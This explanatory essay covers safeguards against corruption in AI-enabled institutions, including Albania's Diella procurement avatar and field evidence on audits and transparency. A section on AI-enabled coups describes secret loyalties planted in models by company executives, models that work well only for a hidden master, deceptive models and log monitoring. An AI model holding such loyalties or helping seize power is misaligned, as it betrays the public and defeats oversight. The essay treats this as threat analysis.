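# Transparency, decentralisation, peer trust and measured results as safeguards against corruption in AI-enabled institutions

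## Corruption, capture and what AI changes about them

Corruption is the abuse of entrusted power for private gain. Efforts to prevent it have long relied on publishing accounts, splitting authority between offices, asking colleagues to vouch for one another, and judging officials by results. These safeguards developed in institutions staffed by people. Governments, companies and armies are now handing part of their work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A safeguard that restrains clerks and soldiers may not restrain software that does the same jobs, or it may restrain software better, since software has no relatives to favour and can keep a record of everything it does. The outcome depends on how each safeguard works in detail and on who controls the software.

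### Terms

A procurement officer who awards a road contract to a bidder in exchange for cash is corrupt in the plainest sense, because the officer has sold a decision that others trusted them to make.

Institutional corruption includes lawful conduct that diverts an institution from its purpose. For example, members of a legislature might spend half of every week courting donors from the industries they regulate. Even if every donation were legal and declared, and no member had sold a vote, the legislature would still be attending to donors before voters.

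Capture means that a narrow group gains lasting control of an institution, or of a safeguard, that is meant to serve others. An aviation regulator is captured if it hires its inspectors from one airline, sends them back there afterwards and lets the airline draft the rules, even if nobody paid a bribe. Capture differs from ordinary corruption mostly in how long it lasts, because a group that controls the institution does not have to pay a new bribe for each decision.

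An AI-enabled institution is an organisation in which AI systems do a substantial part of the deciding, advising, monitoring or enforcing. One example is a benefits office where a model reads each claim, recommends an award and flags suspected fraud, even if a clerk signs every letter. The term does not cover an office whose staff only use a chatbot to edit their emails.

*Bribes for bias*, by the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, defines "corrupt AI" as the abuse of AI systems by public power holders for private gain. Under this definition, the person is corrupt and the AI system is the instrument. The definition leaves out company executives, who also hold power on behalf of others and matter a good deal in what follows.

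Corrupt AI comes in two forms. A politician may commission a system for a bad purpose, such as faking videos of an opponent, or somebody may exploit a weakness in a useful system. For example, a doctor can alter a few pixels in a photograph so that a diagnostic program labels a harmless mole as cancerous, and then prescribe expensive treatment. Transparency International also describes "algorithmic capture", in which somebody manipulates a system so that it consistently favours one group, for instance by changing the code of an electronic procurement program to steer contracts to cronies.

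The danger is partly one of scale, since one altered program can affect millions of decisions. A bribed official breaks a rule to favour one client, but an altered program can make the favour part of its criteria, so an auditor who checks each decision against those criteria will find no violations.

Transparency International grants that moving services online also has a real benefit, because it takes discretion away from officials and with it many chances to ask for a bribe. Automation therefore plausibly removes many small opportunities for corruption while creating a few very large ones.

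### The many-hands argument

Some abuses are too big for one official. Rigging a national election, jailing the opposition or staging a coup takes soldiers, clerks, technicians and police, and any of them might balk. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the case that AI could remove this obstacle. Reduced to premises, the argument runs as follows:

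1. A large abuse of power needs the cooperation of many people.
2. Some of those people will refuse, delay or leak, so a leader has to win them over, frighten them or give up.
3. AI systems can do those people's jobs.
4. An AI system obeys whoever has the authority to instruct or train it, unless somebody has built it to do otherwise.
5. Therefore a leader who replaces people with AI systems needs fewer people to agree.

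The more people a corrupt scheme needs, the harder it is to keep secret. If a scheme needs *n* people and each independently has a probability *p* of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Taking 2 per cent as an invented value for *p*, a scheme of ten people stays secret about 82 per cent of the time, and a scheme of 200 people less than 2 per cent of the time. The same pattern holds for any small value of *p* above zero, so even a slight chance that each person will act on conscience becomes a strong check if the scheme needs enough people.

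If the leader replaces 190 of the 200 people with copies of one AI model, the copies will mostly behave alike in the same situation because they share their training. If one refuses, nearly all will. Any tampering with the original will also be present in every copy. In the formula, *n* therefore drops from 200 to about eleven, because the ten remaining people are still independent chances of exposure but the 190 copies together count as roughly one.

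Premise 1 is somewhat too strong. Between 1950 and 2010 more than 200 coups succeeded, and as Forethought points out, a few battalions have sometimes been enough where the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in. A coup therefore needs a modest number of active participants and many more people who stand aside. Officers also watch one another, which breaks the formula's assumption of independence, and plotters do well when they can make success look inevitable. Human reluctance is a weaker check than the formula suggests, but it is still a check, and it continues after the seizure of power because a new ruler needs people to run the economy and they can strike. Rulers with an AI workforce could ignore the strike, and could in time dispense with their own supporters too.

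Premise 3 is a claim about AI's capabilities, and coups require far more capable AI than everyday corruption does. The report's coup scenarios assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, which the systems of April 2025 did not. To steer contracts to a friend, an official needs only a program that scores bids and some influence over how it scores them.

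That leaves premise 4, the claim about obedience. Forethought divides the ways in which it could come true into three risk factors.

Singular loyalty is open obedience to one leader or a small group. It can arise without a plot. Suppose engineers under pressure to deploy quickly train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots will then carry out an illegal order in some situations. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want compliant systems, and because they hold legitimate authority, it is hard to specify exactly where obedience should stop.

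A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. On this account, the most likely source is an executive at an AI company. Once AI systems do most of the company's research, the executive could tell them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later generations until one was used in a ministry or an army. In 2025, researchers could already train models to deceive users about their aims, but the deception was crude and easy to find. How well auditors could find a better-hidden loyalty is a separate technical question.

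Exclusive access means that only a few people can use certain capabilities. It is the only factor that does not require any institution to adopt AI. A small group with far better hacking or planning tools than its rivals could break into other people's systems, build weapons in secret or outmanoeuvre its opponents. Access can narrow because fewer companies can afford to compete, and also within a company, when the best models replace the researchers who used to work with them.

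The factors reinforce one another. Openly obedient systems can be used to plant secret loyalties. A secretly loyal system can work at full effort for its real master while performing badly for everyone else, which in effect gives that master exclusive access to its full abilities.

### Objections

The first objection is that developers can build AI systems to refuse, an exception that premise 4 allows. Forethought recommends this. Its proposed rules would have AI systems follow the law, refuse to help anyone get around a developer's security or insert secret loyalties, and, in government, refuse to serve partisan interests. In April 2025, it thought existing rules for AI behaviour had not been written with coups in mind.

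The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models, and uses in training them, flatly prohibits the models from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control of society, the military or the economy. It compares a model that refuses to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and it says the model should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. However, the constitution covers only the company's general-access models, and a government or an executive might use a different model.

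Written rules are also hard to apply in some cases. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may each insist that the other is breaking the law. Much of the groundwork for a seizure of power looks like lobbying or routine security work, and may look suspicious only across many separate sessions. A more basic difference from the human case is that a model's refusals come from its developer, whereas a soldier's conscience does not belong to the army. In 2025, employees at AI companies could use "helpful-only" versions with few guardrails. Refusal training therefore protects the public less well from a developer than from its customers.

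The second objection is that AI systems are easier to monitor than people. Officials can agree on a bribe in person without leaving a trace, but an operator can store all the text that AI agents exchange. Forethought wants AI companies to log activity and review it afterwards, because some misuse shows up only as a pattern. This seems right, and easier monitoring is probably the largest advantage that automation offers honest overseers. But logs help only if someone who does not answer to the suspect reviews them. Transparency International notes that moving decisions to AI leaves fewer people who could report wrongdoing, and that those who remain may lose the training to recognise it. Senior executives might also demand unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal risk.

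A third objection is that human staff have often obeyed improper orders. People carried out every one of those 200-odd coups, and people sign crooked contracts every day. If staff mostly comply, replacing them with AI removes little protection against corruption, and a well-trained model might refuse more dependably than they did.

This objection has considerable force, but it misunderstands the human check, which never required most people to refuse. In the arithmetic above, the large scheme is almost always exposed even though 98 per cent of participants keep quiet. When one model replaces many people, there is no such minority who might speak out, and much depends on whether the model's single answer is right. The argument that automation weakens the check therefore still holds where the would-be abuser, or someone the abuser can influence, decides what the AI system will refuse.

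### Diella, the AI "minister"

Albania has made the best-known attempt to use AI against corruption in government, and the central issue was who controls the system. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual minister for public procurement. He promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible", according to the German broadcaster DW. Diella's avatar appeared on screens in parliament in traditional dress, with a message to members that, unlike humans, it had no relatives to favour.

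El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that Rama also promised that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. This is hard to reconcile with his first promise, because the software cannot guarantee a clean tender if officials keep the final decision. Even if they gave it up, the guarantee would be only as reliable as the people who run the software.

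Diella had less legal standing than the title suggested. Within two weeks, Kayser-Bril pointed out in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that the system was not really part of the government, and that a decree made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it. Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht* records Rama joking that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal" to her father.

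The system had started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT specialist, told DW that it was "just a chatbot" and that nobody outside knew what data it relied on. Almost a year after the appointment, its role in tenders was still unclear. El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that the head of the Public Procurement Agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and staff had only just finished drafting the technical specifications.

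According to a November 2026 video message delivered by the Diella avatar and reproduced in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, Diella has had more than 3 million interactions as a help desk and helped issue over 160,000 documents since its launch. The same message describes the overhaul of procurement as still to come.

Meanwhile, AKSHI, the agency behind it, had come under investigation. Tirana Times reports that on 16 December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecution office, SPAK, announced that it was investigating rigged tenders there. SPAK put the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest.

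The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, published its own investigation in August 2026. According to the summary in IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur, runs a company that had filed complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. According to Meçe's account in 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, men in a car with a police siren seized him in August 2025, put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints.

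IntelliNews states that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and El País (Uruguay) adds that there is no sign of anyone using the platform for wrongdoing. The speaker of Russia's lower house, at a meeting that Vladimir Putin attended, repeated a story that the AI minister had itself been caught stealing. Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026) traces that story to a Croatian satirical website.

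Press coverage up to November 2026 records no trial or conviction in the criminal case, so the accusations remain allegations. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies, but had indicted none of them. Albeu's *VIDEO/ Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* names eight accused in all, including a former deputy director of the Tirana police. In October 2026 Karçanaj, by then the agency's former director, had to report to prosecutors twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*.

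Albania's Constitutional Court has addressed responsibility in passing. On 8 October 2026 it rejected a request by 39 opposition members of parliament to strike down the decrees behind Diella's appointment, largely because it had no power to review decrees of that type. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*, the court described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. It said that the official to whom the law gave the power remains responsible for anything a public body does through AI, and that institutions must be able to suspend such a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

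No one has shown that Diella has judged any tenders yet, so the case is no evidence either way on whether AI can judge them honestly. It is much better evidence of whom someone trying to capture procurement would target. Bribing the evaluators of every ministry's contracts is laborious, but an AI evaluator would put all those decisions under one agency, which answers directly to the prime minister and whose leaders are accused of selling its own contracts. Erjon Curraj, a digital policy specialist cited by 24 Ore, emphasises who controls the data and who vouches for its integrity.

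The case also bears on premise 1. If the prosecutors are right, a scheme worth tens of millions of euros ran with about eight principal participants. Procurement fraud already needed few people, so AI can replace fewer of them than it can in a coup. The obstacles were a competitor with the right to complain and then a prosecution office that Albania created in 2019. A European Union report, quoted by Koha, credits the office with "positive results" against high-level corruption. Rama answered calls for his resignation with figures, saying that AKSHI had saved citizens more than €600 million and 7,000 years of queueing.

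### Four safeguards

Radical transparency makes an institution's records and decisions public by default, so officials have to justify secrecy. Decentralisation divides decisions among people or bodies that cannot give one another orders. In a peer-to-peer trust system, participants' judgements of one another determine who is trusted, without a central certifier. Results-based metrics tie money, promotion or authority to measured outcomes, such as the hours Rama spends queueing.

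Transparency, decentralisation, peer trust and measured results can each be captured, just as an institution can. Each can be tested by asking what a captor would have to buy, forge or switch off. If an AI evaluated tenders, as Albania has planned, a captor could bribe the few people who maintain it, forge the data it reads, or switch off any outside review that might notice the capture.

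## Does publishing what institutions do reduce corruption?

Radical transparency goes further than most freedom-of-information laws, under which institutions release a record only when somebody asks for it. Asking can be dangerous because a request identifies the person who makes it. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, mention the murders of dozens of Indian anti-corruption activists who had requested information under the country's Right to Information Act. Anybody can read a public website without revealing their interest in the information.

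Publication is also different from publicity, which means that people actually learn the facts. Chen and Ganapati (2023), in *Do transparency mechanisms reduce government corruption?*, define transparency as the availability of government information to the public. A ministry can meet that definition with a 900-page file that nobody opens. Beyond publicity, accountability requires someone outside who can demand reasons from an official and impose a penalty. If a whole town knows that the mayor steals, but the mayor appoints the judge and counts the votes, the town has publicity without accountability.

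### Watching the watchers

The best-known case for taking openness much further is *The Transparent Society* (1998), by the science-fiction writer David Brin. Brin expected cameras and databases to spread whatever the law said about them, leaving only the question of who gets to look. The first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, compares two near-future cities full of cameras. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can see them, and there are also cameras inside police headquarters, including the room where officers watch the screens. Brin uses the term "reciprocal transparency" for letting people under surveillance watch those who watch them. Police officers in the second city could still misuse what they know about citizens, but citizens would see them do it.

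In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008) argues that the case for mutual disclosure overlooks differences in power. He gives the example of a police officer who stops someone and demands identification. The officer can search police databases for the name and open a record under it. If the officer shows a badge in return, both people have disclosed the same kind of fact, but the citizen can do much less with it. Mutual disclosure keeps the balance between equals, but it may leave a stronger party just as dominant as before.

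Brin (2008), in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, replied that freedom is safest when citizens know enough to hold one another accountable, and that existing democracies already owe their liberties to this mutual checking. The two positions are compatible. An officer's badge number helps a citizen a good deal if the city has an independent complaints board, but hardly at all otherwise. Brin implicitly assumes that his second city has courts, newspapers and elections that can act on what citizens see.

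It is also unclear who would agree to total openness. Readers of *The Transparent Society*, a later forum essay that defends Brin's idea, predicted that governments would only half implement it, exposing ordinary people's lives while those at the top kept a national security exemption. Its author replied that a half-finished version should be undone completely, but the people with the power to undo it would be those who benefit from the exemption. Total openness would also do some direct harm, such as letting a briber check how someone voted.

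### Five links

Most anti-corruption programmes ask for something much more modest than Brin's second city, such as published budgets, contracts and audit reports. For publication of this kind to deter a corrupt official, five things have to happen:

1. The record is true.
2. The institution publishes it.
3. Somebody reads it and understands what it shows.
4. That person can punish the official, or can get someone else to.
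5. The official foresees all this before deciding whether to steal.

Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the probabilities of the first four, each given that the earlier ones have held. A corrupt act then leads to punishment with probability *abcd*. An official who cares only about money will hold back if *abcd* × *F* > *G*, where *abcd* is the official's own estimate, *F* is the cost of the punishment and *G* is the gain from the theft.

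To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of the four probabilities is 0.8, the official has a 41 per cent chance of being punished. If the first three stay at 0.8 but readers can rarely do anything, so that *d* is 0.1, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, and a theft of $1,000 pays unless the penalty costs the thief nearly $20,000. Better publication cannot make up for a missing penalty, because the expected punishment is then zero however high the other probabilities are.

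The formula is a simplification, because real officials also hold back out of honesty or shame. Publication can also help in a way the formula leaves out. Voters who learn about a theft may replace the thief with someone more honest, even if fear of losing office deterred nobody.

### Is the record true?

In the early 1990s Uganda's central government gave primary schools a grant for their running costs, which the ministry paid out regularly. *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2005) describes a survey of 250 schools that compared the ministry's payments with what each school had received. In 1995 the average school got 24 per cent of its grant, and the median school got nothing. District officials and politicians had taken most of the rest. Publishing the ministry's accounts would not have revealed this, because they correctly recorded what the ministry paid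 out but not what reached the schools.

In an experiment in Indonesian villages, the problem was different because the accounts themselves were false. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages that were each about to surface a road with sand, rocks and gravel. To measure theft without relying on the accounts, engineers dug core samples from the finished roads and estimated how much material the roads contained. Surveyors collected prices from local suppliers and asked villagers what wages they had been paid. The team also built several test roads to measure how much material is normally lost during honest construction. On average, about 24 per cent of the reported spending was missing.

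The villages had reported their prices almost perfectly accurately. Where nobody had announced an audit, the whole gap came from quantities, because the villages had billed for gravel that was not in the road. This makes sense, since anyone can ask a supplier what gravel costs, but measuring how much is in a road requires drilling. A villager reading the accounts could therefore have checked every price and found nothing wrong.

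### Does anyone read it?

After the first survey, Uganda's government began publishing its monthly grant transfers to districts in national newspapers and their local-language editions. Schools could see that money had been sent and ask the district where it was. A second survey found that the average school received 82 per cent of its grant in 2001, although about 30 per cent of schools still got less than two-thirds of theirs.

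Reinikka and Svensson compared schools by their distance from the nearest newspaper outlet, because a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the newspapers caused the change. Head teachers closer to an outlet scored better on a test about the grant's rules and payment dates, and their schools gained more. Reinikka and Svensson then used distance to estimate the effect of this knowledge, on the assumption that distance affects a school's funding only through what the head teacher knows. If that assumption holds, an increase of one standard deviation in a head teacher's test score raised the share of the grant reaching the school by 44 percentage points.

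When development economists retold this story, they credited newspapers alone with nearly wiping out the theft. Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, points out that much else changed in the same years. The government stopped sending districts one lump sum and began paying the school grant, like its other grants, into a separate bank account. In 1997 it abolished compulsory school fees, a hugely popular reform, so parents across the country knew the state was supposed to pay. Foreign donors made their aid conditional on money reaching the schools, and the education ministry ordered audits to show that it did.

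The size of the newspaper effect is uncertain. According to Hubbard, schools with access to newspapers improved by about 14 points more than those without, while the average for all schools rose by about 60. The campaign's full effect could have been larger than 14 points, since district officials who could not tell which head teachers read the papers might have become more careful with all of them. Reinikka and Svensson relied on this kind of group effect in 2004 when they credited the campaign with nearly 75 per cent of the improvement. They dropped the figure from later versions, and Svensson told Hubbard that they had become less comfortable with the assumptions behind it.

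Hubbard also calculates that the real value of the diverted money fell by only 12 per cent, because the total grant had grown so much. This is a useful correction, but it understates the reform's effect. The government paid out roughly 8 billion shillings in 1995 and 39 billion in 2001. If officials had kept taking nearly four-fifths, they would have stolen about 30 billion in 2001, but they took about 7 billion. The data are also consistent with a less favourable explanation, that officials kept stealing about as much as before and let the increase through.

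The reanalysis *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)* confirms that the campaign reduced theft of the grants and, with an improved measure of enrolment, that more children went to school. It does not support the original study's conclusion that pupils also learned more.

Uganda's head teachers had an unusually strong reason to read the figures, which concerned money owed to their own schools. Voters have much less reason to care about any particular table of accounts. In Metaketa I, Dunning and colleagues planned seven coordinated experiments on whether information about politicians changes votes. They completed six, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. Within the two months before an election, randomly chosen voters received a flyer, text message or video about their incumbent's record, covering subjects from attendance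 in the national assembly to irregular municipal spending. Most teams had first asked voters what they believed, so that they could tell whether the information would be good or bad news to each voter.

Neither good news nor bad news had a detectable effect on support for the incumbent. Across 24,007 observations, good news changed support by 0.6 percentage points, and bad news raised it by 0.4 points when it was expected to lower it. Both estimates had margins of error of about three points. The study could probably have detected an effect if about 5 in every 100 voters had changed their choice. The researchers had registered their analysis in advance and promised to publish whatever they found, which makes this null result more credible than most positive ones.

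Voters were poorly informed beforehand, and their beliefs about their politicians had almost no correlation with the facts (*r* = 0.05). The message failed because some voters did not understand it and because, on average, it did not change voters' views of the politician's honesty or effort.

Brazil's public audits had a very different result. From 2003, the federal government chose municipalities by lottery, sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for about ten days, posted summaries of their findings online and gave them to the media. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan compared first-term mayors in 373 municipalities, some whose audits were published before the 2004 elections and others whose audits were published afterwards. Because the lottery determined the timing, the second group is a guide to how the first would have done if voters had not known the findings.

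On average, the audits made no significant difference to re-election. But where auditors had reported two violations linked to corruption, publication before the vote cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, and three violations cut it by almost 14. In towns with a local radio station, two violations cut the chance by 11 points, while a clean report raised it by 17. Voters had apparently expected some corruption and reacted to whether the report was better or worse than they expected.

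Brazilian voters reacted in 2004, but voters in six later experiments did not. Averaging cannot fully explain the difference, because Dunning and colleagues also looked for larger effects where the news was more surprising and found none. A more likely reason is how the information spread. A flyer reaches one voter privately, and that voter doesn't know whether the neighbours have seen it. The Brazilian audit reports went out on the radio, and rival candidates used them in their campaigns. In one small city in Alagoas, the challenger showed the findings on a large screen in the town centre and won by 200 votes.

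Three of the Metaketa teams also gave out the information in public. Together, these trials showed a large effect for good news, due mostly to one trial, and no effect for bad news. The explanation is therefore plausible but far from proved. Ferraz and Finan's result may also partly reflect other differences between towns, since the lottery decided when auditors came but not how corrupt a mayor was or whether a town had a radio station. Their estimates held up when they checked for several such differences, including education and political competition.

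### Can the reader do anything about it?

The Indonesian villages in Olken's experiment were already fairly transparent when it began. The team building each road got its money in three instalments. Before the second and third, it had to explain its spending to an open village meeting, which could refuse to approve the accounts. Usually 30 to 50 of a village's about 2,500 adults came, most of them members of the village elite.

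Olken tried two remedies. In some villages, chosen at random, officials learned before construction that government auditors were certain to inspect the project, when the usual chance was about 4 per cent. Separately, some villages received hundreds of invitations to the accountability meetings, and others received both the invitations and anonymous comment forms, which were summarised at the meetings. The table gives the percentage-point change in missing spending from Olken's simplest analysis.

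| Measure | All main road items | Materials | Unskilled wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | −8.5 | −7.8 | −7.7 |
| Invitations | −2.1 | +1.4 | −18.7 |
| Invitations and comment forms | −2.2 | −2.8 | −9.9 |

Audits reduced missing spending from 27.7 to 19.2 per cent. In the simplest analysis, this reduction just misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). It is significant in most of Olken's alternative analyses, though one lowers the estimate to 4.8 percentage points. The overall effects of the invitations and comment forms are too small to distinguish from zero. However, the invitations brought about 15 more people to each meeting and made it more likely that somebody would raise a corruption problem.

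The table shows that theft of wages fell sharply where villagers got invitations to meetings, but theft of materials did not. Workers who came to a meeting could find out that officials had billed the project for their unpaid labour, and could demand the money for themselves. Better gravel benefits everyone who uses the road a little, so each villager can leave the complaining to somebody else. Villagers seem to have known more about the missing materials than about the missing wages, but they lacked a motive to act on it.

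Comment forms reduced missing spending only where schools handed them out. Where the village government distributed them, members of the elite could capture the process by steering the forms to their own supporters.

The experiment is better described as a comparison of two kinds of openness than as a test of auditing against transparency. In one, an outside expert checked the accounts and told the village what they found, while in the other, more villagers came to hear the accounts from the people who wrote them. The auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and prosecutions were rare, so embarrassment and lost votes were probably most of the penalty. Olken estimated that, with an audit, only about 6 per cent of spending went missing in villages whose head faced an election within two years.

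Parents in Colombia had a stronger motive to monitor than Olken's road users. U4's *What works in anti-corruption*, a review by an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, summarises an experiment by Keefer and Roseth in 208 Colombian schools. Informal audits, combined with mobilising parents as monitors, led wholesalers to deliver more of the school meals they had contracted to supply. Losing bidders also have a strong private motive. People with something to gain are often the best readers of public records, which can give others a reason to intimidate them, as the Albanian competitor's account of threats suggests.

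### Does the official see it coming?

If publication deters corruption, officials should behave better before anyone catches them. Olken found that villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than villages they visited only after the road was finished, so it was the expectation of an audit that improved officials' behaviour. Brazilian mayors seem to respond in the same way. According to U4, Fonseca and Izumi found that mayors who knew they had a high chance of an audit accumulated 46 per cent less wealth than mayors with a lower chance, though the mayors reported their own wealth and may have left some out.

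Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption in a Brazilian municipality by 8 per cent and made later legal action 20 per cent more likely. The sample was 1,949 municipalities between 2006 and 2013, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*. Avis and colleagues infer from a model of how politicians weigh these risks that most of the reduction came from fear of costs other than losing an election. If that is right, the courts mattered more than the voters, which fits fairly well with the Metaketa results.

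Audits may have less effect on permanent staff than on politicians. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim looked at officials in the same Brazilian programme and found little short-run improvement. Management practices improved for four years after an audit, but only in highly corrupt municipalities. Ferrali and Kim find this surprising, since the audits help to remove corrupt politicians and the law also allows severe penalties for corrupt officials.

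Officials who expect scrutiny can also shift their corruption to areas that auditors don't check. Indonesia's auditors checked receipts and inspected roads, but they did not check who had been hired. In audited villages, relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of village government members 8 points more likely. These are large increases, since only about 30 per cent of surveyed households across all villages had such work. One innocent explanation is that project heads were nervous about the audit and wanted workers they could trust, but Olken leans cautiously towards nepotism. If some of the corruption shifted into jobs for relatives, the 8.5 points of recovered spending overstate how much corruption fell.

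### What the reviews add

Chen and Ganapati pooled the results of existing studies in a meta-analysis and found that transparency has a significant but small effect on corruption. Publishing budgets and putting information online had a larger effect than freedom-of-information laws, and publicity and accountability added to the effect.

Many of the underlying studies measure perceived corruption, which can be an unreliable guide to actual corruption. Chen and Ganapati found a larger effect on perceived corruption than on objective measures of it. Perception indices ask experts or business people how corrupt a country seems, and a government that publishes its budget may well seem cleaner to them even if officials steal as much as before. Publication can also make a government seem more corrupt by revealing old scandals. Physical measurements, such as those engineers take by drilling, avoid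 both biases, but few studies include them.

Mugellini and colleagues, in a 2021 meta-analysis that U4 includes in its review, avoided this problem by accepting only randomised experiments, of which they found 29. Raising the chance of an audit or the size of the penalty reduced corruption more than training or organisational reform did, and the effect was stronger against embezzlement than against bribery. This supports the fourth link, but 25 of the 29 experiments took place in laboratories, where participants play a bribery game for an hour or so. That is long enough for a fine to work, but too short for a training programme that slowly changes an office's habits. The games also test reasonably well whether people respond to penalties, but they poorly predict whether a mayor's friends will impose one.

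U4's review counts 55 publications from 2021 to 2025. Of these, 20 found that a measure significantly reduced corruption, 29 found that it did so under limited conditions, 3 found no significant effect and 3 found that it backfired. These totals exactly match fourteen of the eighteen rows in U4's summary table, so they appear to leave out the other four (access to justice, audits, budget transparency and codes of conduct). The detailed list has 13 more publications under those headings, 11 with significant effects and 2 with conditional ones. Including them gives 68 publications, with 31 significant, 31 conditional, 3 null and 3 counterproductive. The omission matters here because audits and budget transparency are the rows that bear most directly on whether publishing what institutions do reduces corruption.

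U4's average scores can hide effects that point in opposite directions. U4 gives a study 2 points if it found significant effects, 1 for conditional effects, 0 for none and −1 if the measure backfired, then averages the scores for each type of measure. Open contracting, which means publishing data on how public contracts are planned, awarded and carried out, averages zero, so U4 describes its effectiveness as insignificant. But that average comes from only two studies, one that found conditional effects and one that found that open contracting backfired.

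Duguay, Rauter and Samuels examined a European Union initiative that made procurement data easier to use. Officials became more likely to award contracts through competitive bidding, and the size of the increase depended partly on scrutiny by campaign groups and investigative journalists. But officials could no longer use what they privately knew about suppliers, and some contracts turned out worse. Martinez and Whitley studied a single Brazilian procurement agency and found that people who can manipulate the flow of data gain new opportunities for control. The first study counts as +1 and the second as −1. Averaging them into "insignificant" hides that open data helped where outsiders used it and may do harm where insiders control it.

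Budget transparency gets a much better score, with four significant and two conditional results. Of those six publications, two review other people's studies, one is a laboratory game, and three rely on indices of perceived corruption or of governance. None is a field experiment. In a count, the laboratory game carries the same weight as Chen and Ganapati's analysis of 56 publications, and a tiny significant effect carries the same weight as a huge one. Researchers and journals also tend not to publish null results, as Dunning and colleagues complain, so the low number of publications that found no effect, 3 of 68, may reflect publishing habits more than actual effects on corruption. U4 is open about much of this and calls its classification imprecise.

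Olken's study of 608 villages, Brazil's audit lottery and the six Metaketa trials deserve far more weight than the tally. They suggest that publication reduces corruption when an independent body has checked the facts and someone with a motive and some power to act hears about them. Publication alone seems to achieve little.

### Can AI do the reading?

An AI system can read every contract a ministry publishes and compare each with thousands of others, which no journalist has time to do. If publication fails to reduce corruption because nobody reads the records, such a system should help a great deal.

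Publishing what institutions do probably reduces some kinds of fraud. Ferraz and Finan describe a road in Bahia that should have cost about 1 million reais. The municipality paid 5 million, without inviting other bids, to a firm with no construction experience, and auditors later found that the firm had given the mayor's family an apartment. Another town in Bahia set such narrow conditions for a sports complex that only one bidder, which was paying the mayor kickbacks, could meet them. The price, the missing call for bids and the odd conditions all appear in documents, so a program could flag them within minutes of publication, whereas federal auditors came to these towns only because the towns were chosen by lottery.

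The same program would have found very little in Olken's villages, because the fraud consisted of billing for gravel that was never laid. The prices were right and the totals added up.

There is little direct evidence on machine reading. U4 lists twelve studies of technology, mostly on online government services, electronic procurement and digital payments. These are still somewhat informative about automation. In Kenya, firms that adopted mobile money became 3.1 percentage points less likely to pay bribes, possibly because each payment leaves a trail, though the sample was only 104 firms. In Ghana, 35 years of computer systems in the customs service did not reliably stop petty corruption, because it was part of how people there worked and dealt with one another.

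False alarms also limit what automated reading can achieve. Suppose a government publishes 100,000 contracts, of which 1,000 are crooked, and a program flags 90 per cent of the crooked ones and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 900 crooked contracts and 4,950 honest ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged contracts are crooked. If investigators have time to look into 500 of them, they will catch about 77 crooked ones. That would be a huge improvement for an honest audit office, which could expect to catch only 5 by choosing 500 contracts at random. But the program raises only *c* in the formula and leaves *d* unchanged, and people still have to visit the sites and then bring cases.

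There is also little reason to expect better summaries to rouse voters. The Metaketa teams had already turned official records into short, clear messages, and most voters' opinions stayed the same. Using AI to read records seems more useful to people who already want to act, such as journalists, prosecutors, rival candidates and losing bidders. It may also help the powerful. One commenter on the forum essay about Brin's idea objected that equal access to raw information does not bring an equal ability to process it, and a government with much better AI than its critics could learn more about them from open records than they could learn about it.

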